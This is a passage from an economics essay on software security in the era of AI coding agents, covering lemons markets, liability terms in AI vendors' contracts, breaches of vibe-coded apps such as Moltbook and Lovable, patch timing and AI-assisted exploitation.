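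Access to the source code, which the agents had in both studies, is a harder problem. The booking system runs on the founders' server, so the clinic sees only its web pages and would need the founders' permission to attack them. The founders could run the review themselves and show the clinic a clean report, but they could also run it several times and show only the best result. If each run independently had a 30.1% chance of missing the flaw, three runs would have a 66% chance of producing at least one clean report. So the buyer, or an outsider the buyer trusts, needs to control the test.

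A clean report also applies only to the version that the reviewer examined. The founders can use a coding agent to add a feature the next day, which could introduce a new flaw. Older kinds of testing have the same problem. *Bad security wins out?*, an essay on the lemons problem in computer security, says that a vendor has usually released a new version by the time a laboratory finishes testing the old one. Automated review has an advantage because a buyer with access to the code could repeat it after every change.

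Attackers can run the same tools repeatedly. How much this matters depends on why a review missed a flaw. If the agent missed it by chance, an attacker who runs the agent again will probably find it. If the agent is bad at recognising that kind of flaw, attackers with the same agent will tend to miss it too until a better model comes out, so a clean report is fairly good evidence about today's risk but poor evidence about next year's. Attackers without the source code face some of the same difficulties as the clinic, although they test the software without asking permission.

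### What buyers rely on now

Buyers now use other signs of quality, such as a seller's brand, a demonstration, a questionnaire or a penetration test, in which specialists try to break into the product with its owner's permission.

A well-known brand could be a sign of better security, because a company with many customers has more to lose from a scandal. But buyers may choose a well-known brand for reasons other than security. Grigg quotes the security researcher Ross Anderson as saying that managers often buy products they know are second-rate or even defective from big-name suppliers, because this lowers their risk of being fired if something goes wrong.

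Demonstrations mainly show features. In The CyberWire (2016), Vilas Naralakattu of Pinnacle Advisory Group describes how his firm chose a login system. He asked other firms and a security company that serves financial advisers what they used, then watched a demonstration that included reports on who was connecting and how. From these sensible steps he could learn whether the product had the functions he wanted, but not whether someone could get around the login.

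The market for firewalls, which filter the traffic entering a network, suggests that buyers who can't compare security choose products by what they can see. According to *Bad security wins out?*, more than a hundred firewall products competed in the late 1980s, and the winners were those that were easy to set up and use, not the most secure. This is an observation, and the essay includes no measurements of the products' security.

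Buyers use security questionnaires to ask sellers about encryption, staff training, testing and the like. The answers depend on the seller's own assessment, and some evidence suggests that such assessments are poor. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) discusses research by the market-research company Forrester for Microsoft and the security firm RSA. Nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. These companies were rating their own defences, not products for sale, but a seller answering a questionnaire makes the same kind of judgement and has a reason to be generous.

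Grigg borrows a theory from the economist Michael Spence that helps explain what a better sign would need. Spence studied how employers use degrees to judge applicants. A degree can distinguish able applicants from others only if it is cheaper or easier for able people to get. Questionnaires already do badly by this standard, and AI may make them worse. PA Consulting recommends AI tools that fill in assessment answers from a company's existing records and pass them to a person for approval. This saves honest sellers time, but it also makes polished answers easy for any seller to produce.

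A penetration test is better evidence because someone other than the seller tries to attack the product. It is also widely available. *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), from the UK's technology ministry, DSIT, draws on a survey of 200 companies that sell software security services, and penetration testing was the service they mentioned most often. Across all the services in the survey, 39% cost less than £5,000 a year per customer and 7% cost £50,000 or more. The ministry concludes that price is unlikely to be a major barrier for smaller organisations.

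That may be right for the seller of a successful product, but less so for the buyer of a small one. A clinic that paid £1,200 a year for its booking system would be unlikely to spend £4,000 on testing it. Twenty clinics could afford the test together, but each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The seller is better placed to commission the test, but then the clinic again has to trust a report that the seller paid for and chose to show.

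Penetration tests are also limited. Grigg compares them to hiring a burglar to test an alarm, since one burglar won't find every gap and the next may work differently. More than 15 years later, Venture in Security argued that there was still no reliable way to test security products. Both are discussing products built specifically to stop attackers. Ordinary software is in part easier to test, because a specialist can check for common flaws such as the one on the invoice page. These tests can prove that a flaw exists, but passing one shows only that this tester found none in the time available.

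Anderson and Moore suggested that the market price of a newly discovered vulnerability could measure security, since flaws that are harder to find should cost more. Two companies were already buying vulnerabilities in 2006, but they didn't publish their prices. Coding agents could make a similar measure practical for small products. A buyer could ask how many dollars' worth of automated attack a product had withstood, and would learn more from a $5 attack that succeeded than from a questionnaire.

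Better information would not be enough if buyers didn't value security. George Mason University's *The Cybercriminals Are Winning. Why Don’t Consumers Care?* (2022) describes a study of mobile apps by Menon, Sanyal and Siponen that found consumers were more reluctant to pay for extra security than for extra features. In the ministry's survey, the companies that saw little interest in their services most often said that business clients thought their existing protection was sufficient or underestimated the risk of a breach. These companies sell protection, so they may be too quick to call their clients complacent. But if they are right, some buyers would not pay 130 even for software they knew was secure, and secure sellers would struggle even if buyers had a perfect test.

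### Firms that build their own software

Some buyers are leaving the market and using coding agents to make their own software. According to Forkast, the consultancy McKinsey found in 2026 that 32% of organisations had decided against buying off-the-shelf software and built their own with coding agents. EY (2026) surveyed at least 500 senior decision-makers in the US and found that many were developing custom software in-house. PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* gives five examples, all firms with 20 to 70 staff. They cancelled contracts with Salesforce or HubSpot, whose products store information about customers, and cut their software costs by 40 to 80%.

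This removes the lemons problem between seller and buyer. The firm can read its own source code, run an automated review and act on the result without having to convince anyone. In the example where review and repair cost an average of 15 and add 30 to the software's value, the firm would keep the whole gain of 15.

But it gets that gain only if it knows to look. A firm that subscribes to software also pays the vendor to handle maintenance and security. The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* reports the NCSC's warning that firms could replace these services with "bespoke enough" software of their own, which may be hard to maintain and prone to flaws. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, notes that the makers of coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code's correctness, so quality assurance falls entirely on the firm. The firm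 is then its own supplier and may be as uninformed as the founders of the booking system.

Retool's *The build vs. buy shift* suggests that people vary in how carefully they check AI-generated code. Retool sells a platform for building internal tools, so its respondents may not be typical. Only 8% of them used AI-generated code without changing it, but just 44% tested thoroughly before deploying anything. Even thorough testing may cover only whether the software works. Expertise probably makes a difference, and those who most need a review are the least likely to notice that they need one. According to ITPro, the NCSC has observed that experienced programmers tend to find AI-generated code far below the standard they require, while people with little technical experience often produce code with serious problems.

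The risk also depends on what firms build. Klotz expects in-house development to make most sense for simple utilities and for software that sets a firm apart from its competitors, and expects firms to keep buying most regulated and critical systems. A meeting-room scheduler that only staff can reach gives an attacker little to steal, but a replacement for Salesforce holds the names, contact details and purchases of the firm's customers, who have even less opportunity to inspect it than a clinic has to inspect the booking system.

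## Who bears the losses

The third premise is that people other than the seller bear part of the loss when an attack succeeds. How much this distorts the market depends on who those people are. A clinic that buys the booking system can ask for a lower price or a promise of compensation if its records leak, but its patients had no say in the purchase.

An externality is a cost that a decision imposes, without compensation, on people who have no part in the decision. Here, the decision is how much to spend on security. The clinic's loss is not strictly an externality, because the clinic is a party to the sale. If it knew that the software had a 5% chance each year of a breach costing it £10,000, it would pay £500 a year less than for safe software, which would reduce the founders' income. If the founders gave the clinic a warranty, a promise to pay for the loss, they would carry the risk themselves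 and the clinic wouldn't have to judge the code. A patient has no contract with the founders and so can't ask them for a lower price or a warranty.

### Buyers, patients and strangers

When the booking system leaks the clinic's invoices, the clinic has to investigate, write to its patients and perhaps replace the software. A contract with the founders could cover all of those losses. Patients can also suffer losses of their own, for example if someone uses their address for fraud or their employer learns of their treatment. The contract will cover these only if the clinic chooses to protect its patients. The clinic has some reason to do so, since unhappy patients may leave. But patients seldom know what software a clinic uses, so the clinic bears only part of their loss.

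An attacker who hijacks the founders' server might ignore the invoices and use the machine to send fraudulent emails or flood a stranger's website with traffic. The clinic might notice only that pages load slowly. Strangers bear nearly all of this loss, and no contract could have priced it, because nobody knew in advance who they would be.

The line between adopters and third parties is harder to draw when the flaw is in a library, a ready-made component that thousands of programs reuse. The makers of the logging library Log4j give it away, so there is no price to reduce. A programmer who builds it into a product has adopted it and could inspect it first, but the people who use that product are third parties. Inspection also helps every other adopter. Suppose 1,000 products share a library whose flaw carries an expected loss of $500 for each, and an audit costs $20,000. The audit is worth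 $500,000 to the adopters together, but none of them gains more than $500 by paying for it. An adopter who uses a coding agent may not even know there was a choice, because, as *When the Vibes Are Off* (Kemper, 2025) points out, the agents find open-source components themselves.

### How the seller's share affects spending

The internalised share, *s*, is the fraction of the total expected loss that falls on the party choosing the level of security. The founders who would have lost £300 of an expected £5,000 loss had an internalised share of 6%.

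A small model shows how much this matters. A seller spends *c* thousand dollars on security, and the probability of a breach is 0.2 × e^(−c/20). With no spending it is 20%, and every further $20,000 cuts it by about 63%. A breach costs everyone together $1 million, or 1,000 in the same units. The seller chooses *c* to minimise its own costs:

c + s × 1,000 × 0.2 × e^(−c/20)

An extra thousand dollars of spending adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about 10s × e^(−c/20) from the second. The seller stops spending when these amounts are equal, at c = 20 ln(10s). If *s* is 0.1 or less, the first thousand dollars saves the seller no more than it costs, so the seller spends nothing.

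| Internalised share | Security spending | Breach probability | Spending plus everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $46,000 | 2% | $66,000 |
| 0.3 | $22,000 | 6.7% | $89,000 |
| 0.1 | $0 | 20% | $200,000 |

Suppose that $100,000 of the loss falls on the seller, $200,000 on buyers and $700,000 on third parties. If buyers can't judge security and have no warranty, the seller considers only its own loss and spends nothing on security. If buyers can judge security, they will pay less for risky software, so the seller in effect bears their loss too, and its share rises from 10% to 30%. The seller then spends enough to achieve about five-sixths of the possible saving, because the first dollars spent on security prevent the most loss. Achieving the rest requires making the seller account for third parties' losses.

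The shape of the curve is an assumption, and cheaper security would change the result. If $5,000 bought the same reduction in risk as $20,000 does above, a seller with a share of 0.1 would spend about $7,000 and the breach probability would fall to 5%. This supports the hope that AI tools will improve security by making it cheaper, but a seller who bore the whole loss would reduce the probability to 0.5%.

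Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion about AI agents in general. In their model, many firms deploy agents and each chooses how much effort to put into verification, meaning checking what the agents produce. The harm comes from work that is both unverified and contrary to what people wanted:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − v) L

Here *L* is the amount of work the agents do, *v* is the verified share of it, and τ measures how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions. If agents do 1,000 units of work, 60% of it verified, and τ is 0.9, the harm is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40 units. Each firm adds verification until the cost of a little more equals its internalised share of the harm that the addition prevents. Each addition costs more than the last, so any share below 1 leads to less verification than is best for everyone. As the share approaches zero,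 so does verification. In the spending model, verification reaches zero at a share of 0.1, because the first dollar has only a limited benefit.

In Catalini and colleagues' model, one firm's verification also adds to a shared library of tools, precedents and knowledge that makes checking easier for all. Even a firm that paid in full for its own breaches would verify too little, because it would get nothing for this help to others. The paper doesn't estimate the internalised share of any real firm, but contracts give some idea of it for AI vendors.

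### How contracts divide the loss

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, as available in February 2026. Vendors typically grant users the rights to the generated code and make them responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI requires users to evaluate the output, with human review where appropriate. GitHub's terms place full responsibility for Copilot's suggestions on the user.

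Some vendors' terms leave losses with the user. Anthropic supplies its service "as is", meaning without promises about quality, and caps its liability to users. Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to indemnify them, or cover their losses. Cursor's indemnity covers claims over unauthorised use, broken laws and content the user submits, while JetBrains' extends to claims about the generated output.

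Treude found one important exception, in which OpenAI indemnifies business customers for some claims about output unless they disabled or ignored its citation, filtering or safety features. The mention of citations suggests that the main concern was copyright rather than security breaches.

Two vendors' terms show what this means for someone like the founders. Lovable's platform lets people with no training build whole applications by describing them. Its *Terms of Service* (2026, updated in August) make the user "solely responsible for reviewing, validating, and using any AI Output" and do not guarantee that the services will be secure. On standard plans, users may not upload health information or other sensitive data, and they must indemnify Lovable against claims that arise if they do. Founders who put patients' treatment records on a standard plan would probably break this rule, and if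 patients then sued Lovable, the founders would have to cover the cost.

Lovable also charges for each action its AI takes, and gives no refund when the output is wrong or the user has to regenerate it, except where the law requires one. Lovable therefore earns a little more when the founders find a flaw and ask the agent to fix it.

Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual subscribers, cap the company's total liability at the user's fees for the previous six months or $100, whichever is greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the cap is $120. If a breach cost $1 million, the cap would limit Anthropic's share of the loss to about 0.01%. Users also agree to indemnify Anthropic against claims about any product they develop with the service. Customers who build on Anthropic's models through its API have separate commercial terms.

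Large companies can negotiate, but the standard terms for businesses can be similar. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, uses a *Master Services Agreement* for business customers that disclaims all liability for the consequences of accepting output or failing to review it. Courts may refuse to enforce some of these clauses, since some countries' laws override them.

Dividing losses this way has some justification. The AI vendor doesn't know whether a customer is building a holiday planner or a hospital database, and the customer decides what data goes in. If vendors had to pay for every breach, careful users would pay higher prices to cover careless ones. But a customer who can't read code will struggle to review it, while the vendor can protect all its customers at once. Suppose a safer default setting costs $1 million to develop and prevents an expected loss of $1,000 in each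 of 100,000 applications. It would prevent $100 million in expected losses, 100 times its cost. A vendor that bore just over 1% of those losses would pay for the setting, but one that bore 0.01% would not, unless it expected the setting to attract customers.

Software sellers can pass on losses in turn, and Kemper notes that many limit their warranties to avoid liability. If the founders did the same, the clinic would have little claim against them, and they would have almost none against their AI vendor. Catalini and colleagues expect that once failure has a real price, companies selling AI agents will compete on their ability to guarantee results and pay for failures. The standard terms above show little sign of this so far.

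### Careless neighbours

Even a firm that bears the whole loss from its own breaches may have little reason to protect itself if the firms it deals with are careless. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal analysed this problem in *Interdependent Security* (2003), using airlines as an example. An airline that screens every bag it accepts can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

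Two hypothetical firms have systems that exchange data. A breach would cost either firm $1 million. A direct attack on an unprotected firm has a 20% chance of succeeding, and protection costs $150,000 and stops all direct attacks. An unprotected neighbour also has a 30% chance of passing on a successful attack, whether or not the firm is protected.

If the neighbour is protected, protection saves the firm an expected $200,000, which is more than it costs. If the neighbour is unprotected, protection cuts the firm's expected loss from $440,000 to $300,000, a saving of only $140,000, which is less than it costs. The saving is smaller because the firm can lose its secrets only once, and in some cases an attacker would have got in through the neighbour anyway. With one unprotected neighbour, protection saves p × L × (1 − q), where *p* is the probability of a direct breach, *L* is the loss and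 *q* is the probability that the neighbour passes on an attack. With five unprotected neighbours, the last factor becomes (1 − q)⁵ and the saving falls to about $34,000.

Both firms can therefore stay careless, each expecting to lose $440,000, although both could be safe for $150,000 each. Neither gains by protecting itself alone. But if someone compels or pays one firm to protect itself, the other will follow voluntarily. Because of this effect, which Kunreuther and Heal call tipping, a rule or subsidy may not have to reach every firm.

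How one firm's carelessness affects others depends on how attackers behave. When they scan the internet for the easiest target, a careless firm may draw them away from better-protected ones, which makes protection worth more. Carelessness does the most harm to others when firms trust each other's data or hold each other's passwords and keys.

### Moltbook and applications built with Lovable

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows how exposed keys can spread a loss. Its founder said publicly that he had not written any of its code. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the security company Wiz says its researchers browsed the site in January 2026 and within minutes found the key to the site's database in code that every visitor's browser downloads.

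Applications that use Supabase, the database service, are supposed to publish such a key, so publishing it was not in itself a mistake. They are also supposed to control access with row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each visitor can read or change. These rules do the same job as the check missing from the booking system's invoice page. Moltbook had none, so anyone with the key could read and alter the whole database. It contained about 35,000 email addresses, private messages, and 1.5 million access tokens, which let their holder post as any agent. Some of the messages contained keys to OpenAI accounts, so Moltbook's missing rules also put the owners of those accounts at risk.

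Moltbook's team spent a little over three hours fixing the problem with Wiz's help, in four rounds of repairs. Wiz paid for the search and presumably gained publicity from it. Users whose keys were exposed had to replace them or risk strangers running up charges. Wiz deleted the data it had accessed but does not report whether anyone else had copied it, what users lost or whether anyone compensated them. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, found the same hole independently, so an attacker could have found it too. Wiz's Gal Nagli told Fortune (2026) that his team had seen the same exposure in many other vibe-coded applications.

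Lovable's case is larger and better documented. Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, gives a first-hand account in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025). In March 2025 he found that he could read the email addresses of about 500 users of Linkable, a site built with Lovable. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 projects from Lovable's public showcase. In 170 of them (10.3%), missing or faulty row-level security let strangers read data, including names, phone numbers, payment details and keys to paid services. The scan covered only home pages, so it could have missed exposures behind a login, but showcase projects may not be typical of everything built with Lovable.

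Palmer emailed Lovable on 21 March. The company confirmed receipt three days later but sent no further reply. On 14 April another engineer announced that he had extracted people's debts, home addresses and keys from Lovable sites. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that this took him 47 minutes. Lovable released a security scanner on 24 April. According to Palmer, it checked only whether access rules existed, not whether they worked. In May, without paying, he added a record to Linkable's database that marked him as having paid.

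Unusually for hosted software, the flaw received a CVE entry. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) marks it as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data. Lovable's current contract also assigns customers that responsibility, but Albergotti reports that in April 2025 the company told users a site built with its service was "pretty much guaranteed to be secure". In the same thread, it recommended a human security review for sensitive data. Alex Stamos, SentinelOne's security chief, told Albergotti that letting visitors connect directly to a database is risky and that the odds of doing it correctly are extremely low. Customers who couldn't program could hardly have judged that design.

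The people whose details were exposed lost privacy, and Lovable's customers risked charges on their stolen keys. Neither Palmer nor Albergotti reports any compensation. The engineer's post proves that an outsider could take the data, but not that criminals did, and the total loss is unknown.

In February 2026, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 flaws in a Lovable-hosted education application that exposed more than 18,000 users. According to SC Media's *Lovable platform faces scrutiny over app vulnerabilities and data leak*, one function blocked logged-in users and admitted people who had not logged in. Lovable again replied that its users were responsible for fixing security problems before publishing.

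In May 2026 the security company Red Access reported 380,000 publicly accessible applications and other items built with tools from Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) confirmed several exposures, including a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Red Access also listed a hospital's summaries of doctor-patient conversations. Base44 and Lovable objected that they had not received the addresses needed to investigate, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the applications had deliberately made them public.

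Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, told Axios that users choose whether an application is public and can change the setting with one click. A year earlier, when a competitor's sites were exposed, he had told Albergotti that novices could not be expected to audit security settings and that tools should make accidental exposure hard. The cases differ because a privacy switch is much easier to understand than a database rule. But according to Red Access, some of the tools made applications public unless the user changed the setting, the kind of default he had argued against.

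### Reputation as a penalty

Sellers may lose customers, contracts and market value after a breach, in which case they bear part of the loss even if no contract or law makes them pay. Economists measure the loss of market value with event studies, which compare a company's share price after bad news with the price that wider market movements would predict. In 2007, Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal used this method to study announcements of flaws in software companies' products. The companies lost about 0.6% of their market value on average, and more if the flaw was severe or no patch was ready.

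For a company worth $10 billion, 0.6% is $60 million. If the flaw's total expected cost was $200 million, the internalised share would be 0.3, which in the spending model is enough to cut the chance of a breach by two-thirds. Large listed companies therefore have a real incentive to avoid flaws. Adding expected fines and compensation to the $60 million would count them twice, because investors have already taken them into account.

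In a newer study, a 2018 working paper on successful cyberattacks against companies, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues found a narrower effect. Share prices fell significantly when attackers took consumers' financial information, and sales growth then slowed at large companies and retailers. Other attacks had little effect. If this holds for smaller firms, a leak of treatment records might cost a seller much less than a leak of card numbers, even if the patients mind it more.

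The company behind the booking system has no share price for a breach to lower, and its founders can't lose more than the business is worth. If it is worth $50,000 and a breach causes $1 million in total losses, the founders bear at most 5% of them. They can also close the company and start another under a new name. Customers can punish a seller only for breaches they trace to it. If a traced breach would cost the seller 30% of the total loss in lost business, but customers trace only one breach in five, the expected penalty is 6% of the total loss. Coding agents make such small sellers more common.

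Kemper expects business customers to turn away from vibe-coded software for developers with stricter standards, but concedes that demand for security has so far done little to make products more secure. Lovable's response in 2025 suggests one reason. The company merely acknowledged a private report, but added a scanner within ten days of being publicly embarrassed. Bad publicity clearly mattered to Lovable, but customers could see that the scanner existed much more easily than they could tell what it failed to check.

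## Why sellers release early and patch later

A seller who cares about security still has to decide when to pay for it. The founders of the booking system could test for another month before launching, or launch now and fix flaws as they are discovered. Launching early has two advantages for a software seller. Early customers are costly for a rival to win over, and one patch can repair every copy.

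### The value of being first

Ross Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), an early paper in the economics of information security, explains why sellers rush to release software. Many products are worth more to each user when others use them too. The first copy is expensive to make but further copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone pushes the price towards zero. Switching to another product also takes time and money. These effects tend to produce one dominant firm, and an early start improves a seller's chance of becoming that firm.

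Anderson cites a result from network economics that a customer base is worth the total its customers would have to spend to switch to a competitor. If each clinic would have to spend £500 to move its records and retrain its staff, a base of 1,000 clinics is worth £500,000. A later rival with a safer product would have to offer each clinic at least £500 in lower prices or better service to win it over.

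Anderson argues that in such markets, the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" is perfectly rational. A new platform also has to attract developers, and strict security makes their work harder. He uses this to explain why Windows 95 had so little security.

The argument fits some products better than others. A social network such as Moltbook would be worthless without users, but a clinic gains little when another clinic adopts the same booking system. The seller of a booking system therefore benefits from being first mainly because of switching costs.

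### A model of release dates and repairs

*Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, models a seller that can release a buggy product early and invest in fixing it later. In the model, a patch costs a fixed amount to produce, however many copies it repairs.

Some invented figures show why the fixed cost matters. A seller offers a booking program that clinics install on their own computers. Releasing it a month early earns £50 in extra profit per clinic, but leaves in a flaw that a month of testing would have removed. There is a 5% chance that attackers use the flaw before the clinics install a patch, which would cost £4,000 per clinic. The expected loss is therefore £200 per clinic. The seller's internalised share is 5%, so it bears £10 of that. Writing the patch costs £2,000. With *N* clinics, the seller's gain from releasing early is:

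N × (£50 − £10) − £2,000

By releasing early, the seller loses £1,200 with 20 clinics, breaks even with 50 and gains £6,000 with 200, so a larger market favours an earlier and buggier release. If the product were a machine and each repair required a £60 visit, early release would lose £20 per clinic however many clinics there were. Arora, Caulkins and Telang likewise find that market size does not affect the quality of physical goods. For comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a maker of physical goods would, but also invests more in support afterwards.

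The paper concludes that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society. Market size probably explains this too, because a monopolist's high price keeps some customers out and a smaller market favours a later release. The 2003 working paper, Arora, Caulkins and Telang's *Sell First, Fix Later*, adds a competitor. The firm that offers customers more value then enters earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and get more patches.

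An early release with bugs can therefore be good for customers. But the result covers bugs in general, many of which only annoy the product's own users. Security flaws can also harm third parties, which is a reason to wait longer. The next table adds everyone's losses to the example with 200 clinics, assuming that having the program a month sooner is worth £30 to each clinic beyond what it pays. If clinics install the patch in one week instead of four, the chance of an attack falls from 5% to 1.25%.

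| Effect of releasing a month early | Clinics patch after four weeks | Clinics patch after one week |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per clinic | £200 | £50 |
| Seller's gain if it bears 5% of the loss | £6,000 | £7,500 |
| Gain for everyone together | −£26,000 | £4,000 |
| Seller's gain if it bears the whole loss | −£32,000 | −£2,000 |

Whether early release is wasteful depends largely on whether patches reach users before attackers do. When patching is slow, the seller profits from releasing early but the overall result is a net loss. Fast patching turns that into a net gain, but a seller who had to bear the whole loss would still wait, because the £30 benefit goes to the clinics. Making sellers pay for every loss could therefore delay some useful software.

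### How coding agents change the calculation

Coding agents make the first version faster to build, which makes testing seem slow by comparison. If a product takes six months to build, a month of testing delays the launch by a sixth. If an agent builds it in a week, a month of testing means the launch takes about five times as long, and rivals with their own agents can launch in the meantime.

However, agents may also reduce the reward for being first. Some small firms have already used them to replace products from Salesforce and HubSpot. If an agent cut each clinic's switching cost from £500 to £100, the base of 1,000 clinics would be worth only £100,000, and a safer latecomer could win them over more easily.

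Cheaper patches can shorten the time that users are exposed, but they also make "fix it later" a better plan for the seller. If an agent reduced the cost of the patch from £2,000 to £200, the break-even point would fall from 50 clinics to five, so early release would pay even for very small sellers. Those sellers may also use the time they save to launch more products, each of which needs maintenance.

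Patches help only if defenders find a flaw before attackers do. Anderson illustrated the difficulty with a product that has a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours finds about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which would require 100 million hours.)

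If agents let both sides test 1,000 times as much, the same arithmetic favours the defender. The attacker finds about 1,000 bugs, but the defender has only about a 0.005% chance of missing any given bug, so the defender has probably found all of those too. This assumes that the defender still tests 10,000 times as much as the attacker and that someone fixes nearly a million bugs, but the founders of the booking system do no security testing. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's David Chismon expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences are still immature.

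Defenders already have far more flaws to deal with. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed vulnerabilities in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation*. The increase mostly reflects how fast people and AI tools find flaws, so it doesn't show that new code has become worse. But sellers still have more patches to write, and users have more to install.

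### How soon attacks begin

A patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. Google's researchers think attackers may be using AI to speed up this comparison. After an AI research agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's software, the company disclosed it. One group of attackers was exploiting the flaw within four days, and five more had joined by the end of the first week, Greig reports.

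Several security companies have measured how much time defenders typically get:

- Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for serious flaws in the third quarter of 2026, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*. It tracked 43 newly exploited flaws, 34 of which attackers could use without logging in or tricking a user.
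- CrowdSec's *Exploitation in 2026* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws seen on its customers' and users' servers since late 2024. Attacks on 36% began within a day of publication, and on another 27% within a week.
- Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimates that the average time to exploitation was minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began before a patch existed (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The average had been 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

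A few flaws that attackers exploited months before the patch can pull Mandiant's average below zero, even if most attacks come after a patch is released. Installing the patch immediately would not have prevented those early attacks.

*The vulnerability that gets you is nine months old* (Heaton, 2026) found a median of 272 days between publication and confirmed exploitation for 1,656 flaws in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. The gap was more than a year for 47% of them. These figures overstate the delay, because the catalogue started in 2021 with many older flaws, and an entry can come long after the first attack. Still, they show that old flaws remain useful to attackers while some users haven't patched.

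Many users take months to patch. The credit-rating company Moody's found that the median time to patch was 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 days for others (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The data come from February 2026, so patching may have sped up since. If attacks start after three days, a user who patches after 87 days is exposed for 12 weeks.

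Attackers exploit only a small fraction of the flaws that researchers disclose. Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with tens of thousands of disclosures. The measurements above cover only exploited flaws, so they show how quickly attacks come but not how likely they are. A seller who expects its flaws to go unexploited may reasonably see little reason to delay a launch.

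### The rise in AI-assisted attacks in autumn 2026

Attackers' use of AI could make that luck less common. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a blog post of 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using software, originally designed for authorised security testing, that lets AI agents carry out attacks. They combined it with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Martin says one such tool, Artex, was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission.

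The NCSC said these tools work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, although they are noisy and therefore easy to detect. They exploited no new kinds of weakness, and standard good practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen. This suggests that the main problem is getting people to apply known protections. Good practice also includes finding problems that may not need a patch, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected database connection, which someone has to know to look for.

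Earlier evidence showed a much smaller role for AI. Mandiant did not consider AI the direct cause of breaches in 2025, and only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked in the third quarter of 2026 involved operational use of AI. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said the surge in AI-driven discovery of vulnerabilities had not led to a similar surge in exploitation. That quarter ended in September, just as the rise the NCSC describes was beginning, so the two accounts are compatible. The NCSC gave no count of attacks, so the size of the rise is hard to judge.

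Cheap, exhaustive searches matter most for obscure software. Few attackers would have spent a day on a booking system used by 20 clinics, but an agent can test it along with thousands of others. Yet this higher risk may hardly change the seller's decision. If the chance of an attack in the four-week example doubled to 10%, the seller would still gain £4,000 by releasing early, while the combined net cost to everyone would rise from £26,000 to £66,000.

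### When patches fail to arrive

Some users don't patch because testing and installing an update takes work, as *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* points out. Their unpatched software also raises the risk for others on the network. *Market Segmentation and Software Security* proposes charging users for the right to decide when to update and giving a discount to those who accept automatic updates. Hosted software, such as the founders' booking system, doesn't rely on users to patch because the seller installs the updates.

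But the seller has to remain willing to patch the product, and can abandon that plan once the product stops making money. Suppose only two clinics still use the booking program, and each brings in £50 a month. A £2,000 patch would cost 20 months of income, so the seller would probably leave the flaw in place or close the business, unless a law required updates. Even a £200 patch would cost two months' income. Agents make it cheap to launch products that never find many customers, and some of these will stay online with people's data in them after their makers have lost interest.

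Owners who can't read their own code may not know they need a patch. They can learn about a flaw in a ready-made component from public vulnerability lists, but only if they know their agent used it. The founders might first hear about the missing check on their invoice page from an attacker. They would also struggle to tell whether the agent's repair had worked. Even with Wiz's help, Moltbook's team needed four rounds of repairs.

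## Whether competing on capability benchmarks makes AI vendors neglect security

AI vendors could reduce the number of security mistakes their coding agents make, and each improvement to an agent would reach every customer. Companies that sell software written with these agents would then have fewer patches to write. But one premise of the argument for market failure is that customers reward vendors for what is easy to see, such as speed, price and scores on coding benchmarks.

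### A model of effort on two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs that combine several tasks. If an employer pays only for the results it can measure, workers put less effort into everything else. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores, for example, may spend less time teaching creative thinking. An AI vendor is in a similar position if the market pays it for working code but not for secure code.

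Suppose a vendor puts effort *f* into function and effort *s* into security, and its profit is:

f + qs − (f² + s² + 2kfs)/2

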